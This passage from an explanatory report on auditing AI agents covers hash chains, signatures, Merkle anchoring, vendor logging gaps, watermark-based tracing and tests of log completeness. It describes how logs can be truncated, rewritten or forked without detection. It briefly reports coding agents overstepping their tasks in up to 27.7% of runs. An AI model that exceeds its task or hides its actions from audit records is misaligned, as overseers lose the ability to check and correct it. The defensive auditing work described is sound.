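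Logging settings can also cause gaps. Solace logs a permitted tool call at the "debug" level and a refused one as a warning, with no separate threshold for audit records. An operator who keeps only "info" and above would presumably lose the records of permitted calls. If the counter still advances for those lost records, the log will have many gaps that have nothing to do with tampering.

Sequence numbers can't show that the end of a log is missing. If a process crashes with events 45 to 47 still in memory, the log stops at 44. Sharif's format therefore ends each session with a close record that includes the number of records. If a start record has no matching close record, the session is "orphaned", and someone should find out why.

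The phase markers that Nian and colleagues propose apply the same idea to parts of a run. An approval phase that opens and closes with zero requests is much better evidence that no approval was requested than an empty log is. Hermes similarly sends exactly one `on_human_input_resolved` event for each request for human input, whether the person answered, the request timed out or the harness withdrew it. A request without that event points to a lost event or a crash.

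An idle agent and a broken logger both leave gaps in the log, so a logger should also write a *heartbeat*, a regular entry that shows it still works. The dispatcher for Hermes's task board sends an event on every cycle, even when it has no work to assign. If a logger writes a heartbeat every minute, a longer gap shows roughly when logging stopped and resumed. The heartbeat should include the latest sequence number and the count of dropped events. It must also go through the same queue and storage as the audit records, since otherwise it shows only that the process is running.

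A heartbeat would also help auditors notice when someone turns logging off. Solace lets operators disable audit logging for a component, and access control then still works but leaves no audit records. The component's ordinary log shows that audit logging is disabled, but an auditor who searches only for audit records would probably miss it.

### How a hash chain works

Sequence numbers help to find accidental losses, but anyone who can edit the log can renumber it. A *hash chain* makes this harder by storing the hash of each record in the next one. Sharif's formula is:

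prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(JCS(record *N* − 1))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. JCS is a fixed way of writing a JSON record. Without JCS, software could save the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash.

Here is the chain for the quarterly report, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column is what a verifier calculates.

| Record | Content | `prev_hash` | Hash of this record |
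|---|---|---|---|
| 0411 | Session starts | None | 9e07 |
| 0412 | Intent: email `report.pdf`, status "draft" | 9e07 | c41a |
| 0413 | Outcome: mail server accepted the email | c41a | 07d2 |
| 0414 | Reply: "I've sent the quarterly report" | 07d2 | b63e |

Suppose someone changes "draft" to "final" in record 0412. The record's hash becomes, say, 58f9, but record 0413 still stores the old hash, c41a, so the verifier reports a mismatch. If they remove record 0412 instead, record 0413 comes right after record 0411, whose hash, 9e07, doesn't match c41a either.

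The type of mismatch is a clue to its cause. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service for agents, distinguishes between a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, and a record whose own hash is wrong. A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent, since a crash or a faulty disk can also break a chain.

The chain doesn't reveal any of these changes:

- Someone removes records 0413 and 0414. The other two still match, and the log now looks as if the harness crashed before it could save the outcome. As *BioFirewall* (2026), about a screening system for agents that design genomes, points out, every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.
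- Someone edits record 0414, which has no later record to contradict it.
- Someone edits record 0412 and recalculates every hash after it.
- Someone deletes the whole session. In Sharif's format every session starts a new chain, so no other chain breaks.
- The agent sends a second email and the harness never logs it. All four records still match.

### Keys, signatures and anchors

A secret key prevents an outsider from recalculating the hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log that includes a key in each hash, and tests it against five kinds of tampering: changing a field, removing a middle entry, swapping entries, inserting a false hash, and forging an entry together with the link to it. The verifier detected all 500 attempts, but the check is deterministic, so repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence. The tests did not include removing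 entries from the end of the log, which the key alone wouldn't reveal.

With a keyed hash, anyone who can check the log can also forge it, because both tasks use the same key. A *digital signature* avoids this because the recorder signs each record with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sharif recommends that a component other than the agent write the records and sign them with its own key. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their scale for evidence integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones. But an operator who holds the private key can still change an old record and sign it again.

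An *anchor* is a copy of the latest hash in a place the operator can't alter. If an outside party holds the note "four records, latest hash b63e", the log will no longer match it after someone cuts off the end, edits the last record or rewrites the chain. The anchor can be kept in write-once cloud storage, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), it proves that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and makes any later change detectable. It doesn't prove that the record was true. If the operator also controls the anchor, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

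### The Agent Flight Recorder

Anchoring every record separately would be expensive, so Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, anchor them in batches with a *Merkle tree*. The recorder hashes the records, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the *root*. For the four records above, with ‖ for joining two values, the root is:

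*M* = H(H(9e07 ‖ c41a) ‖ H(07d2 ‖ b63e))

To prove that record 0412 belongs to the batch, the operator gives the auditor that record, the hash 9e07 and the combined hash of the last two records. The auditor recalculates the root without reading the other records, which might contain someone else's data. In a batch of 100 records, the proof needs only seven hashes.

The recorder then links the batches by computing *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁) for each batch *t*, so a missing batch breaks the link to the next one. Only this 32-byte value and a link to the previous value go onto the blockchain.

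Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions for each kind of attack. In a *fork*, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
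| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With ten positions, 90% means the chain missed one, the last event in the log. The Merkle tree caught it because the recorder had already stored the batch's hashes. An attacker who could rewrite those hashes too would succeed unless there was an anchor. The test was also slightly favourable because 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100. A real log would often end partway through a batch, and only the chain would protect those last events until the recorder closed the batch.

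The full system takes a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. This is an increase of about 27 microseconds, not the roughly 48 given in the paper, which is the total. Either figure is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

Less frequent anchoring is cheaper but leaves recent records exposed for longer. With one event per second and batches of 100, an attacker has up to 100 seconds to rewrite events before the next anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of this size would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten shorten the exposure to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95. The researchers think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute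 have no neutral party they both trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

### Events that never reached the log

Auditors distinguish *integrity*, which means nobody has altered the records, from *completeness*, which means every event has a record. Hashes, signatures and anchors protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to hash. They suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. This would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built such a recorder.

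A second record from another source can reveal an omission. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a ledger of every request to the model and every reply, kept outside the harness's control. Software compares this ledger with the harness's own log. An item found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, while an item found only in the log was invented or rewritten. The ledger would contain the model's request for a second email even if the harness left it out of its log. Like a tool hook, though, the ledger wouldn't show what a script does while it runs.

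### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Some deletions are legitimate. Hermes's `on_session_delete` event includes a reason for each one, such as a user's request or the end of a retention period. But only plugins in the process that deleted the session receive the event, and Nous Research doesn't guarantee its delivery. If a session disappears without such an event, that alone doesn't prove tampering.

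Privacy law can also require an operator to delete data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If the operator removed a record containing someone's email address, the chain would break. Sharif's format instead replaces the record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the identifier, time and `prev_hash` but has the reason and date of the deletion in place of the content. Because the tombstone's hash differs from the original record's, the tombstone also stores the original hash, which the verifier accepts in place of the tombstone's own.

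Anyone who can write a tombstone can blank out record 0412 to hide the draft, and the verifier will accept the result. The format keeps the old signature, but that signature covers the deleted content and no longer matches the record. An operator should therefore keep a separate signed record of who requested and approved each erasure.

The aiAuthZ design needs no exception for deleted content, because its chain covers a hash of each payload and the encrypted payload is stored beside it. The original hashes still match after the service clears a payload at the end of the retention period. The service also marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain.

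Another method is to keep the encrypted data and destroy the key. In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's key isn't enough, because the operator can derive it again from the key for its batch. The batch key comes from a master secret, so destroying only the batch key apparently wouldn't be enough either.

A hash that survives deletion can be a privacy risk too. Sharif recommends keeping `content_fingerprint` in the tombstone, but if this hash is computed without a secret key, it could still reveal a short or predictable text. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can identify someone.

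### When the log can't be written

If log storage fails just before the agent sends an email, the harness can block the email or send it without a complete record. Many systems continue when logging fails. OpenClaw gives an `agent_end` plugin 30 seconds to finish by default, then logs the timeout and continues. The Agent Flight Recorder lets actions proceed when the blockchain is unavailable, which gives someone more time to rewrite recent records.

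When its disk is full, a logging plugin at Hermes's `pre_tool_call` hook can stop the agent only by hanging or raising an error. Nous Research's sample logger uses Python's standard logging module, which by default prints a write error and continues, so a full disk wouldn't stop the email.

With a local buffer, this choice comes up less often. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, so one gigabyte of local disk could hold 50 to 100 days of records, or fewer if they include full payloads. An outage of the central log is therefore rarely a good reason to stop an agent. If the local disk fails too, the harness should block irreversible actions such as emails and payments, but it could reasonably let a file search continue. However, buffered records stay on the agent's machine until the connection returns, and whoever controls that machine could alter them.

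Sharif requires the recorder to write an error record documenting the gap when logging resumes. For high-risk systems, the operator must also receive an alert about a broken chain within an hour. The error record should include the last sequence number before the failure, the start and end times, the cause and the number of lost events. If the recorder can't determine how many events were lost, it should write "unknown", because an auditor who saw a zero would think there was no need to check the mail server.

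## What gaps have been found in real agent audit trails?

The best-documented gaps are in commercial products, because some vendors publish what their audit records leave out. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic warned business customers that none of its compliance records covered Cowork, its agent for longer tasks with a user's files and connected services. Anthropic has since closed most of that gap, but what a company can see of a Cowork session still depends on the company's subscription and on where the user started the session. The evidence about open-source agents is less direct, because much of it comes from a scan for security flaws that didn't look for missing log entries.

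### 617 findings in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings from a scan of six well-known agent projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Generative Agents, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical and placed 134 (22%) in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings were cases of "tool misuse", where a tool accepts input from the model without validating it.

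The scanner analyses code and configuration files without running them, as Zhang, Nian and Zhao explain in *Agent Audit* (2026). For Python code, it works roughly like this:

1. It finds the functions that a model can call as tools.
2. It marks their parameters, and any text that comes from a model, as untrusted.
3. It follows the untrusted data through the function to find out whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a database query.
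4. It gives each finding a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 elsewhere, and drops sharply if the code cleans the data first.

The rules that Zhang and colleagues describe look for unsafe inputs, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, but none of them checks whether a program logs its tool calls. An agent with a carefully written email tool and no log could therefore pass the scan without any findings. The scanner would flag an email tool that pastes the attachment's path into a shell command, because a specially written path could run a second command, even if the agent's log had a complete entry for every email.

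Nian and colleagues call the findings security measurements, not direct measures of auditability, but argue that the two are connected because a system has to be secure before anyone can trust its records. This argument is convincing if the log is a file on the agent's own machine, where an attacker who can run commands may be able to edit it, but less convincing if a separate service writes the log. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem whether a scan of the code can predict gaps in the audit trail.

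The number 617 is also uncertain. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms, so 87% of its reports were correct. But the same team built the scanner and the benchmark. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings. Automatic triage classed 615 (90%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plugins broad privileges. Of the other 65, 31 were confirmed and 34 still needed human review. The 90% figure may not apply to the six projects, but Nian and colleagues don't say how many findings were confirmed there. The scan could also have missed flaws, because the scanner doesn't follow data from one function to another and does only a simple text search on JavaScript and TypeScript.

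In one of the OpenClaw findings, a skill (a package of instructions that an agent can load) told the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`, which influences its behaviour in later sessions. Unless someone keeps the old versions of that file, an auditor can't tell which instructions the agent had when it sent a particular email. Another skill could run unverified code from the internet, and an auditor couldn't trace what that code did back to the skill.

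### Gaps in published designs

Nian and colleagues also checked eleven earlier works on agent safety, monitoring and accountability against their five dimensions of auditability. None covered all five, and only two protected their records against tampering. One of the eleven, AgentOps, is based on a survey of 17 monitoring tools but doesn't address responsibility or tampering. Aegis records which component made a tool call and in which session, but it records only part of the chain back to the user and has no way to recover missing logs.

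Other reviews have found a similar pattern. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how someone affected by it could challenge it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments reliably ensure that an agent's actions can be traced to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. These reviews are good evidence of what developers and researchers publish, but weaker evidence of what companies run.

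### Claude Cowork from March to November 2026

The Internet Archive saved a copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) on 27 March 2026. At that time, Cowork was a research preview, and its activity didn't appear in any of three records that companies use for compliance:

- Audit Logs, which list events such as sign-ins and deleted projects.
- The Compliance API, through which a company's own software can retrieve conversations and events.
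- Data Exports, which are bulk copies of an organisation's data.

Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, so a company that missed this advice could have used it for months with no central record of what the agent did.

Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code, at first as a beta for Enterprise customers. According to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, the new endpoints came out on 11 August 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says they return a transcript of each session, including prompts, responses and tool activity, with the user's verified identity and timestamps. The table compares the March article with its successor, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team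 and Enterprise plans*, as of 27 November 2026.

| Record | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | Cowork not included | Cowork included, on Enterprise plans |
| History of sessions on a user's computer | Administrators can't export it | Enterprise administrators can retrieve it, but not delete it |
| Audit Logs | Cowork not included | Not stated |
| Data Exports | Cowork not included | Not stated |
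| Monitoring through OpenTelemetry | Available, but no replacement for audit logging | More detailed, but still no replacement |

The March statement about Cowork is therefore out of date on the Compliance API, but it still matters for investigations of older sessions. If someone complains in November about an email that Cowork sent from a laptop in May, the only transcript is presumably on that laptop, unless the user has deleted it.

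Some gaps remained after August. The announcement excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The 21 November version of Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* still lists only the terminal and the desktop app for Claude Code. If an engineer moves a task from the terminal to the browser, the company's record would therefore apparently no longer cover it.

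Audit Logs are available only to Enterprise customers, and the cheaper Team plan also lacks the Compliance API. Cowork is still on by default for Team customers. They can monitor it centrally through OpenTelemetry events, but Anthropic says these don't replace an audit log.

If a company has enabled Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law (HIPAA), the Compliance API returns Cowork sessions from users' computers only for the most recent 30 days, or fewer if the company's own retention period is shorter. A company that received a complaint six weeks after a session could review that session only if it had already copied it to its own storage.

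Claude can also work inside Slack, in a version called Claude Tag. Harmonic Security's guide *Securing Claude Cowork* claims that the Compliance API doesn't cover Claude Tag and that no single log lists its actions. An auditor would have to consult several logs, especially those of the services Claude used. In Slack channels, Claude acts through its own service accounts, so those logs may not name the person who made the request. The guide is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own pages, because Harmonic sells security products and Anthropic hasn't confirmed the claim in its articles on Cowork.

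When a vendor says that its own product lacks a record, that is strong evidence that the gap existed at the time, since the vendor has little reason to invent one. A statement that a record exists is less reliable because it describes what the product is supposed to capture, and a company can confirm it only by running a session and retrieving the transcript. The announcement also leaves unclear whether the promised content of tool calls for "web and MCP" (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools) includes the commands that Claude Code runs on a developer's machine.

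### Logs that leave out the agent's actions

As of 7 September 2026, Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists no event for tool calls in the "Audit Logs" product. It lists events for sign-ins, invitations, projects, uploaded files and conversations. The export contains identifiers for chats and projects but not their content. If a user asked Claude to email the quarterly report, the log could show that the user signed in and created a conversation, but not that the email was sent.

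The list of events is also old. Nearly all of them date from September 2024, when most people used Claude for conversation and relatively few used it to take actions. The only later additions are two events about data exports, from July 2025. The list suits an administrator who wants to know who joined the organisation or deleted a project.

The OpenTelemetry events come closer to a record of actions. They include tool calls, with their duration and whether they succeeded, and whether a person approved each one. A shared identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt. But by default they don't contain the text of prompts or responses, or the inputs to tools, and an administrator can change this only for some sessions:

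| How the session starts | Default content | Can an administrator add prompts, responses and tool inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| From the desktop app, to run on the computer or in the cloud | Metadata only | Yes, with a policy installed on the device |
| From the web or mobile app | Metadata only | No |
| As a scheduled task in the cloud | Metadata only | No |

If the user asks from a phone for the quarterly report, the events could show that a tool ran successfully at 09:14 and that the user approved it, but not which file it sent or to whom. For tools connected through MCP, the server and tool names are also optional, so the company might not be able to tell from the events that it was the email tool.

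The record can also change without anyone at the company deciding to change it. Some older versions of the desktop app send content unless a policy tells them not to, but send only metadata once they are updated. A security team that relied on the content would then stop receiving it.

An Enterprise customer can fill many of these gaps from the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the events and the API's records share an identifier for the user's account, so an auditor could find a tool call in the events and its content in the API's records. For sessions that run on a user's computer, a company can also install its own security sensor in the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. This option is in beta and doesn't cover cloud sessions, which don't run on the company's machines.

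### Records that begin only when someone turns them on

Claude Enterprise records some activity only while the Compliance API is switched on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training page for administrators, gives two examples: the feed of account and administrative events, and transcripts of sessions on users' machines, such as Cowork and Claude Code sessions. It warns that nobody can fill in the missing period later, and recommends setting up recording before anyone gets access.

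Suppose a company introduces Cowork on 1 September, and on 20 September the finance chief complains about receiving a draft. The administrator then switches on the Compliance API. The company has transcripts from that day on, but not of the session that caused the complaint. It should note the date recording began, so that an auditor doesn't take the missing transcripts to mean that nobody used the agent.

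Coverage also grows one product at a time. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists the Claude add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as covered in beta, including the text of emails that Claude drafts. Another copy of the page omits the add-ins and still lists coverage of Cowork and Claude Code as beta. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy of the vendor's documentation with the log, because the current page may not describe what the product recorded six months earlier.

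### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes an investigator has no log at all, only a text that several agents wrote together, such as an analysis that someone pasted into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested *implicit execution tracing*, the method of hiding a statistical signature in each agent's text. It works like this:

1. Each agent has a secret key. Whenever the model is about to choose a token, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The preceding token also affects which ones these are, so the signature isn't a fixed list of favourite words.
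2. An auditor later receives the text and a register of all the keys. For each agent *a* and each position *j*, the auditor calculates a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) for how well the token fits that agent's key.
3. A single score means little, so the auditor averages *w* = 64 of them at a time: *f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊₆₃(*a*)) / 64.
4. Where the best-fitting agent's lead over the runner-up shifts clearly, the auditor assumes that a different agent took over. Each segment then goes to the agent whose key fits it best.

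The main experiment used groups of four, five or six agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agents passed messages along a chain, through a central agent (a star) or down a tree. Each of the nine combinations of group size and layout had 484 samples, and the table gives the range across them.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Implicit execution tracing | 81.8% to 86.7% |
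| Two existing watermarks, with a different key for each agent | 74.4% to 84.2% |
| A statistical model of each agent's style | 72.9% to 76.6% |
| Asking GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.2% to 32.1% |

Tracing did best in every setting, but it beat the better watermark by only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points. The two language models, which had no marks to use, did little better than guessing, so most of the benefit comes from marking the text in some way.

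### Finding the agent at fault

A second experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on a harder task, naming the agent that caused a failure. The experiment used Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by groups of agents, in which people have labelled the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The model read the transcripts in three ways, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Transcript | Correct agent without tracing | Correct agent with tracing |
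|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2% to 54.3% | 33.1% to 54.2% |
| Agents' names removed | 0% to 4.2% | 21.5% to 24.5% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 24.5% to 33.5% | 35.3% to 37.0% |

*Auditable Agents* gives the 21.5% to 24.5% from this table close to a token accuracy of 81.8% to 86.7%, but the two ranges measure different things. The token accuracy is the share of tokens assigned correctly in texts that had no names to begin with. The lower range is how often the model blamed the right agent, which it did in at most 54% of cases even with a complete transcript. Comparing the rows of this table, rather than the two ranges, shows the effect of removing the names, which cut the success rate with tracing by between a third and a little over a half.

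The near-zero results without tracing are also unsurprising, because a model has almost no basis for naming the right agent when the transcript calls every agent "Agent". Tracing restores some of that information, but the model's answer is still wrong at least three times in four. That may be accurate enough for deciding whose records to examine first, but not for holding anyone responsible. Tracing also helped little in finding the decisive step. With the names removed, the model found it in 4.5% to 14.7% of cases with tracing and 3.2% to 10.3% without.

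### What recovery can't restore

Implicit execution tracing works only if every agent uses its key while it writes and the auditor has the register of keys. A company that gets its model through a provider's API usually can't adjust token probabilities in the way this requires, so the provider would have to cooperate. Nian and colleagues also assume that the agents are honest, and they didn't test whether an attacker could erase a signature or forge another agent's.

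Ordinary editing weakens the signature. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by more than five. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points. Blacking out names and email addresses made almost no difference, which is useful because a company may have to do this before giving a text to an outside auditor.

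The method also probably couldn't reliably identify the author of a text as short as "I've sent the quarterly report to the finance chief", which has about a dozen tokens, less than a fifth of one window. It is also uncertain how much the method worsens the agents' work. Nian and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics, but with 100 problems in each test, they could have missed a drop of several points.

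Even a perfect result would establish only who wrote the text. The order of the segments shows how the finished text changes from one agent to the next, but not which agents exchanged messages, whether the email tool ran, or which file it attached. It also can't replace a missing record of approval.

No one can add protection against tampering retroactively, either. If a company signs Monday's log on Tuesday, the signature will expose any later change. But if someone removed an entry on Monday night, the shortened log would still pass verification.

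## How can one test whether an audit trail is complete?

An operator can test an audit trail by having the agent perform known, harmless actions and checking which of them appear in the log. The operator also needs a record that the harness didn't write, because a log with gaps can look orderly. *Hearsay* describes such a case in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the log lacked tool calls the model had made. The researchers found the gaps only because they kept their own record outside the harness.

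### The procedure

1. Start from the inventory of interface paths and choose a few actions for each, such as an email to a test mailbox or a new file in a scratch folder. Include an action that the policy should refuse.
2. Write down what the log should contain for each action and which differences are acceptable.
3. Set up an independent source for each kind of action, such as file snapshots, a network log or the receiving service's own records. Use accounts that nobody else uses.
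4. Perform the actions, each with a unique marker such as `audit-test-017`. Put the marker at both the start and the end of any long text, so that a log that cuts the text off loses the second one.
5. Interrupt some of the actions midway.
6. Wait for slow loggers to catch up, then collect the log and the independent records.
7. Compare them in both directions.

Tests should include interruptions because a logger that works in the background can lose its last batch of events in a crash, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. A tester should press stop in some trials and kill the harness process in others, both before and after the tool runs. If the tool sends an email, for example, and the test mailbox receives it, the log needs at least an entry for the attempt. If the mailbox is empty, the log can lack an outcome without being in error.

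Each independent source has gaps. File snapshots from before and after a trial show which files changed, but not temporary files that the agent created and deleted in between. A network log shows which server the agent contacted, but encryption usually hides what it sent. The receiving service has good evidence only of emails that arrived, so its records can't reveal an email that the agent sent but that was never delivered.

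On the agent's machine, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the traffic between agent and model before encryption and combines it with operating system events such as opened files and started programs. This slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%. However, AgentSight follows only processes that descend from the agent, so it misses a job that the agent installs but the system's scheduler starts an hour later, as Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe*. A test that includes such a job therefore needs a source that isn't tied to the agent's processes, and has to continue until the job has run.

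### Comparing in both directions

The comparison has to run both ways to find invented entries as well as omissions. Financial auditors call these two tests occurrence and completeness, and Zhao applies them to agents. In one of Zhao's teaching cases, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three and passes every integrity check. The auditor can't establish who sent the fourth because a person may have used the same account. Testing with an account reserved for the agent largely removes this doubt.

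The comparison can also produce false alarms, because the two records legitimately differ in places. For example, the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so a ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. In one *Hearsay* experiment, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named in advance, and one when they added more exceptions later. That improvement proves little, because exceptions written after seeing the results can be made to fit them. A later experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. Their check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Together with the check for omissions, it found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations.

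An operator can test the comparison between log and ledger by deleting a few entries from a copy of the log and checking that the comparison reports them. Another useful control is to compare a log with the ledger of a different run. *Hearsay* did this with 199 unaltered logs, and the comparison flagged every one, so its rules were not too loose to find discrepancies.

### Two channels for watching coding agents

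Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built an audit system for experiments on whether coding agents do more than the user asked. Its first channel is a *shim*, a set of stand-ins for 31 sensitive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `curl`, which contacts web servers. The shell finds the stand-ins before the real programs, so each use leaves a log entry with the time, arguments and current folder.

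The shim alone wasn't enough because coding agents also have internal tools for reading, searching and editing files, and these never go through the shell. An agent could rewrite a configuration file with its edit tool, and the shim wouldn't log it. Qu and colleagues therefore added the agent's own event stream as a second channel. A short adapter for each agent converts these events to the shim's log format. The system also takes file snapshots before and after each run and keeps a full copy of the folder, so researchers can apply new rules later without repeating the run.

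The two channels aren't equally independent. If the harness omits a read from the event stream it writes, neither the shim nor the snapshots will show it, because reading doesn't change the file. The shim would presumably miss a deletion if the agent calls `/bin/rm` by its full path or deletes the file from a Python script, though the snapshots would still show that the file was gone.

The experiments measured how often agents overstepped their tasks, not how many actions either audit channel missed. In about 7,500 runs with four coding agents, an agent overstepped its task in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model.

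Human reviewers examined 50 runs and agreed with the automatic rules in 19 of the 25 where the rules had found overstepping. Qu and colleagues trace the other six to one type of scenario, in which a rule fired on an empty copy of the files taken after the run. The independent source can also fail, and missing data from it can look like a finding, so a tester should check that it was working in every trial.

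### Four measures of completeness

Nian and colleagues define measures for the first three of their five dimensions of auditability that can summarise such a test:

- The *action coverage rate* is the number of relevant actions with any entry in the log, divided by the number of relevant actions that happened.
- *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves, counting only actions that have an entry. The necessary fields are those an auditor needs to reconstruct the action's outside effect.
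- *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of a run's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that an auditor can identify from the log. A companion measure, the *gap burden*, adds up the length of the missing phases in steps or in time.
- The *policy decidability rate* is the share of policies for which the log supports a verdict of "comply" or "violate".

Suppose a tester seeds 120 actions, 20 on each of six paths, and each log entry needs four fields: tool, target, content and result. The log contains 96 of the actions, and the entries from sub-agents have only the tool and the result.

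| Path | Seeded | Recorded | Action coverage rate | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Terminal | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Desktop app | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| API | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sub-agents | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Scheduled jobs | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Overall coverage is 0.80, but the losses are uneven. The log recorded no actions from scheduled jobs and missed only 4% of the actions on the other five paths combined. A log that recorded 16 of 20 actions on every path would have the same overall coverage but a different fault, perhaps a queue that drops events. For scheduled jobs, the more likely cause is a hook that the harness never loaded.

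The average also depends on how many actions the tester seeded on each path. With four scheduled jobs instead of 20, it would be 96/104, or 0.92, although the log is no better. Leaving out scheduled jobs would raise it to 0.96. Nian and colleagues also define coverage as 1 when no relevant action took place, so an untested path would get a perfect score. Testers should therefore report the result and number of trials for each path next to any average.

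Record fidelity is (78 × 1 + 18 × 0.5)/96 = 0.91. This measure ignores actions without an entry, so if the log lost all the sub-agent entries, fidelity would rise to 1.00 while coverage would fall to 78/120 = 0.65. The two measures should therefore be read together.

To calculate phase coverage, suppose each of the 120 actions has its own turn with four phases (request, policy check, tool call and ending), for a total of 480 phases. The log has 100 requests, 96 tool calls, 100 endings and no policy checks, so phase coverage is 296/480, or about 0.62. If each phase is one step long, the 184 missing phases give a gap burden of 184 steps. The tester can only be sure that the missing phases happened if the independent source also covers policy checks.

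Now suppose the company has ten policies, and three of them depend on the result of the policy check. The log has the fields for the other seven, so the decidability rate is 0.70. This rate overstates what the log can decide, because even those seven policies can't be checked for a scheduled job that left no entry. Zhao points out that one well-documented violation is enough to contradict a claim that every action complied, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no action is missing. Because this log records no scheduled jobs, an auditor could use it to show a violation of any of the seven policies, but not to show that every action complied with them.

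Nian and colleagues don't recommend a passing score for any of these measures, and they haven't yet tried the full set on a deployed system.

### What a perfect result leaves open

An incomplete log can pass a test by luck. If it misses a fraction *p* of events at random, the chance that it records all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and 60 trials, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So after 60 trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 5%. This limit is approximately 3/*n*.

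The upper limit on the miss rate is higher for a single path. In the invented test, all 20 terminal trials were logged, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester would need 299 trials without a miss.

Repeating a test helps detect only losses that occur at random. A path without a logging hook fails every time, so a single action reveals it. A queue that overflows under heavy load may pass 1,000 trials spaced a minute apart, so the tester would have to send a burst of events to make it fail.

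In real use, nobody knows how many actions there were, but two channels make an estimate possible. Suppose one channel has 90 events, the other has 80, and 76 are in both. The second channel caught 76 of the first one's 90 events, or about 84%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is 80/0.844, or about 95:

*N* ≈ (90 × 80)/76 ≈ 94.7

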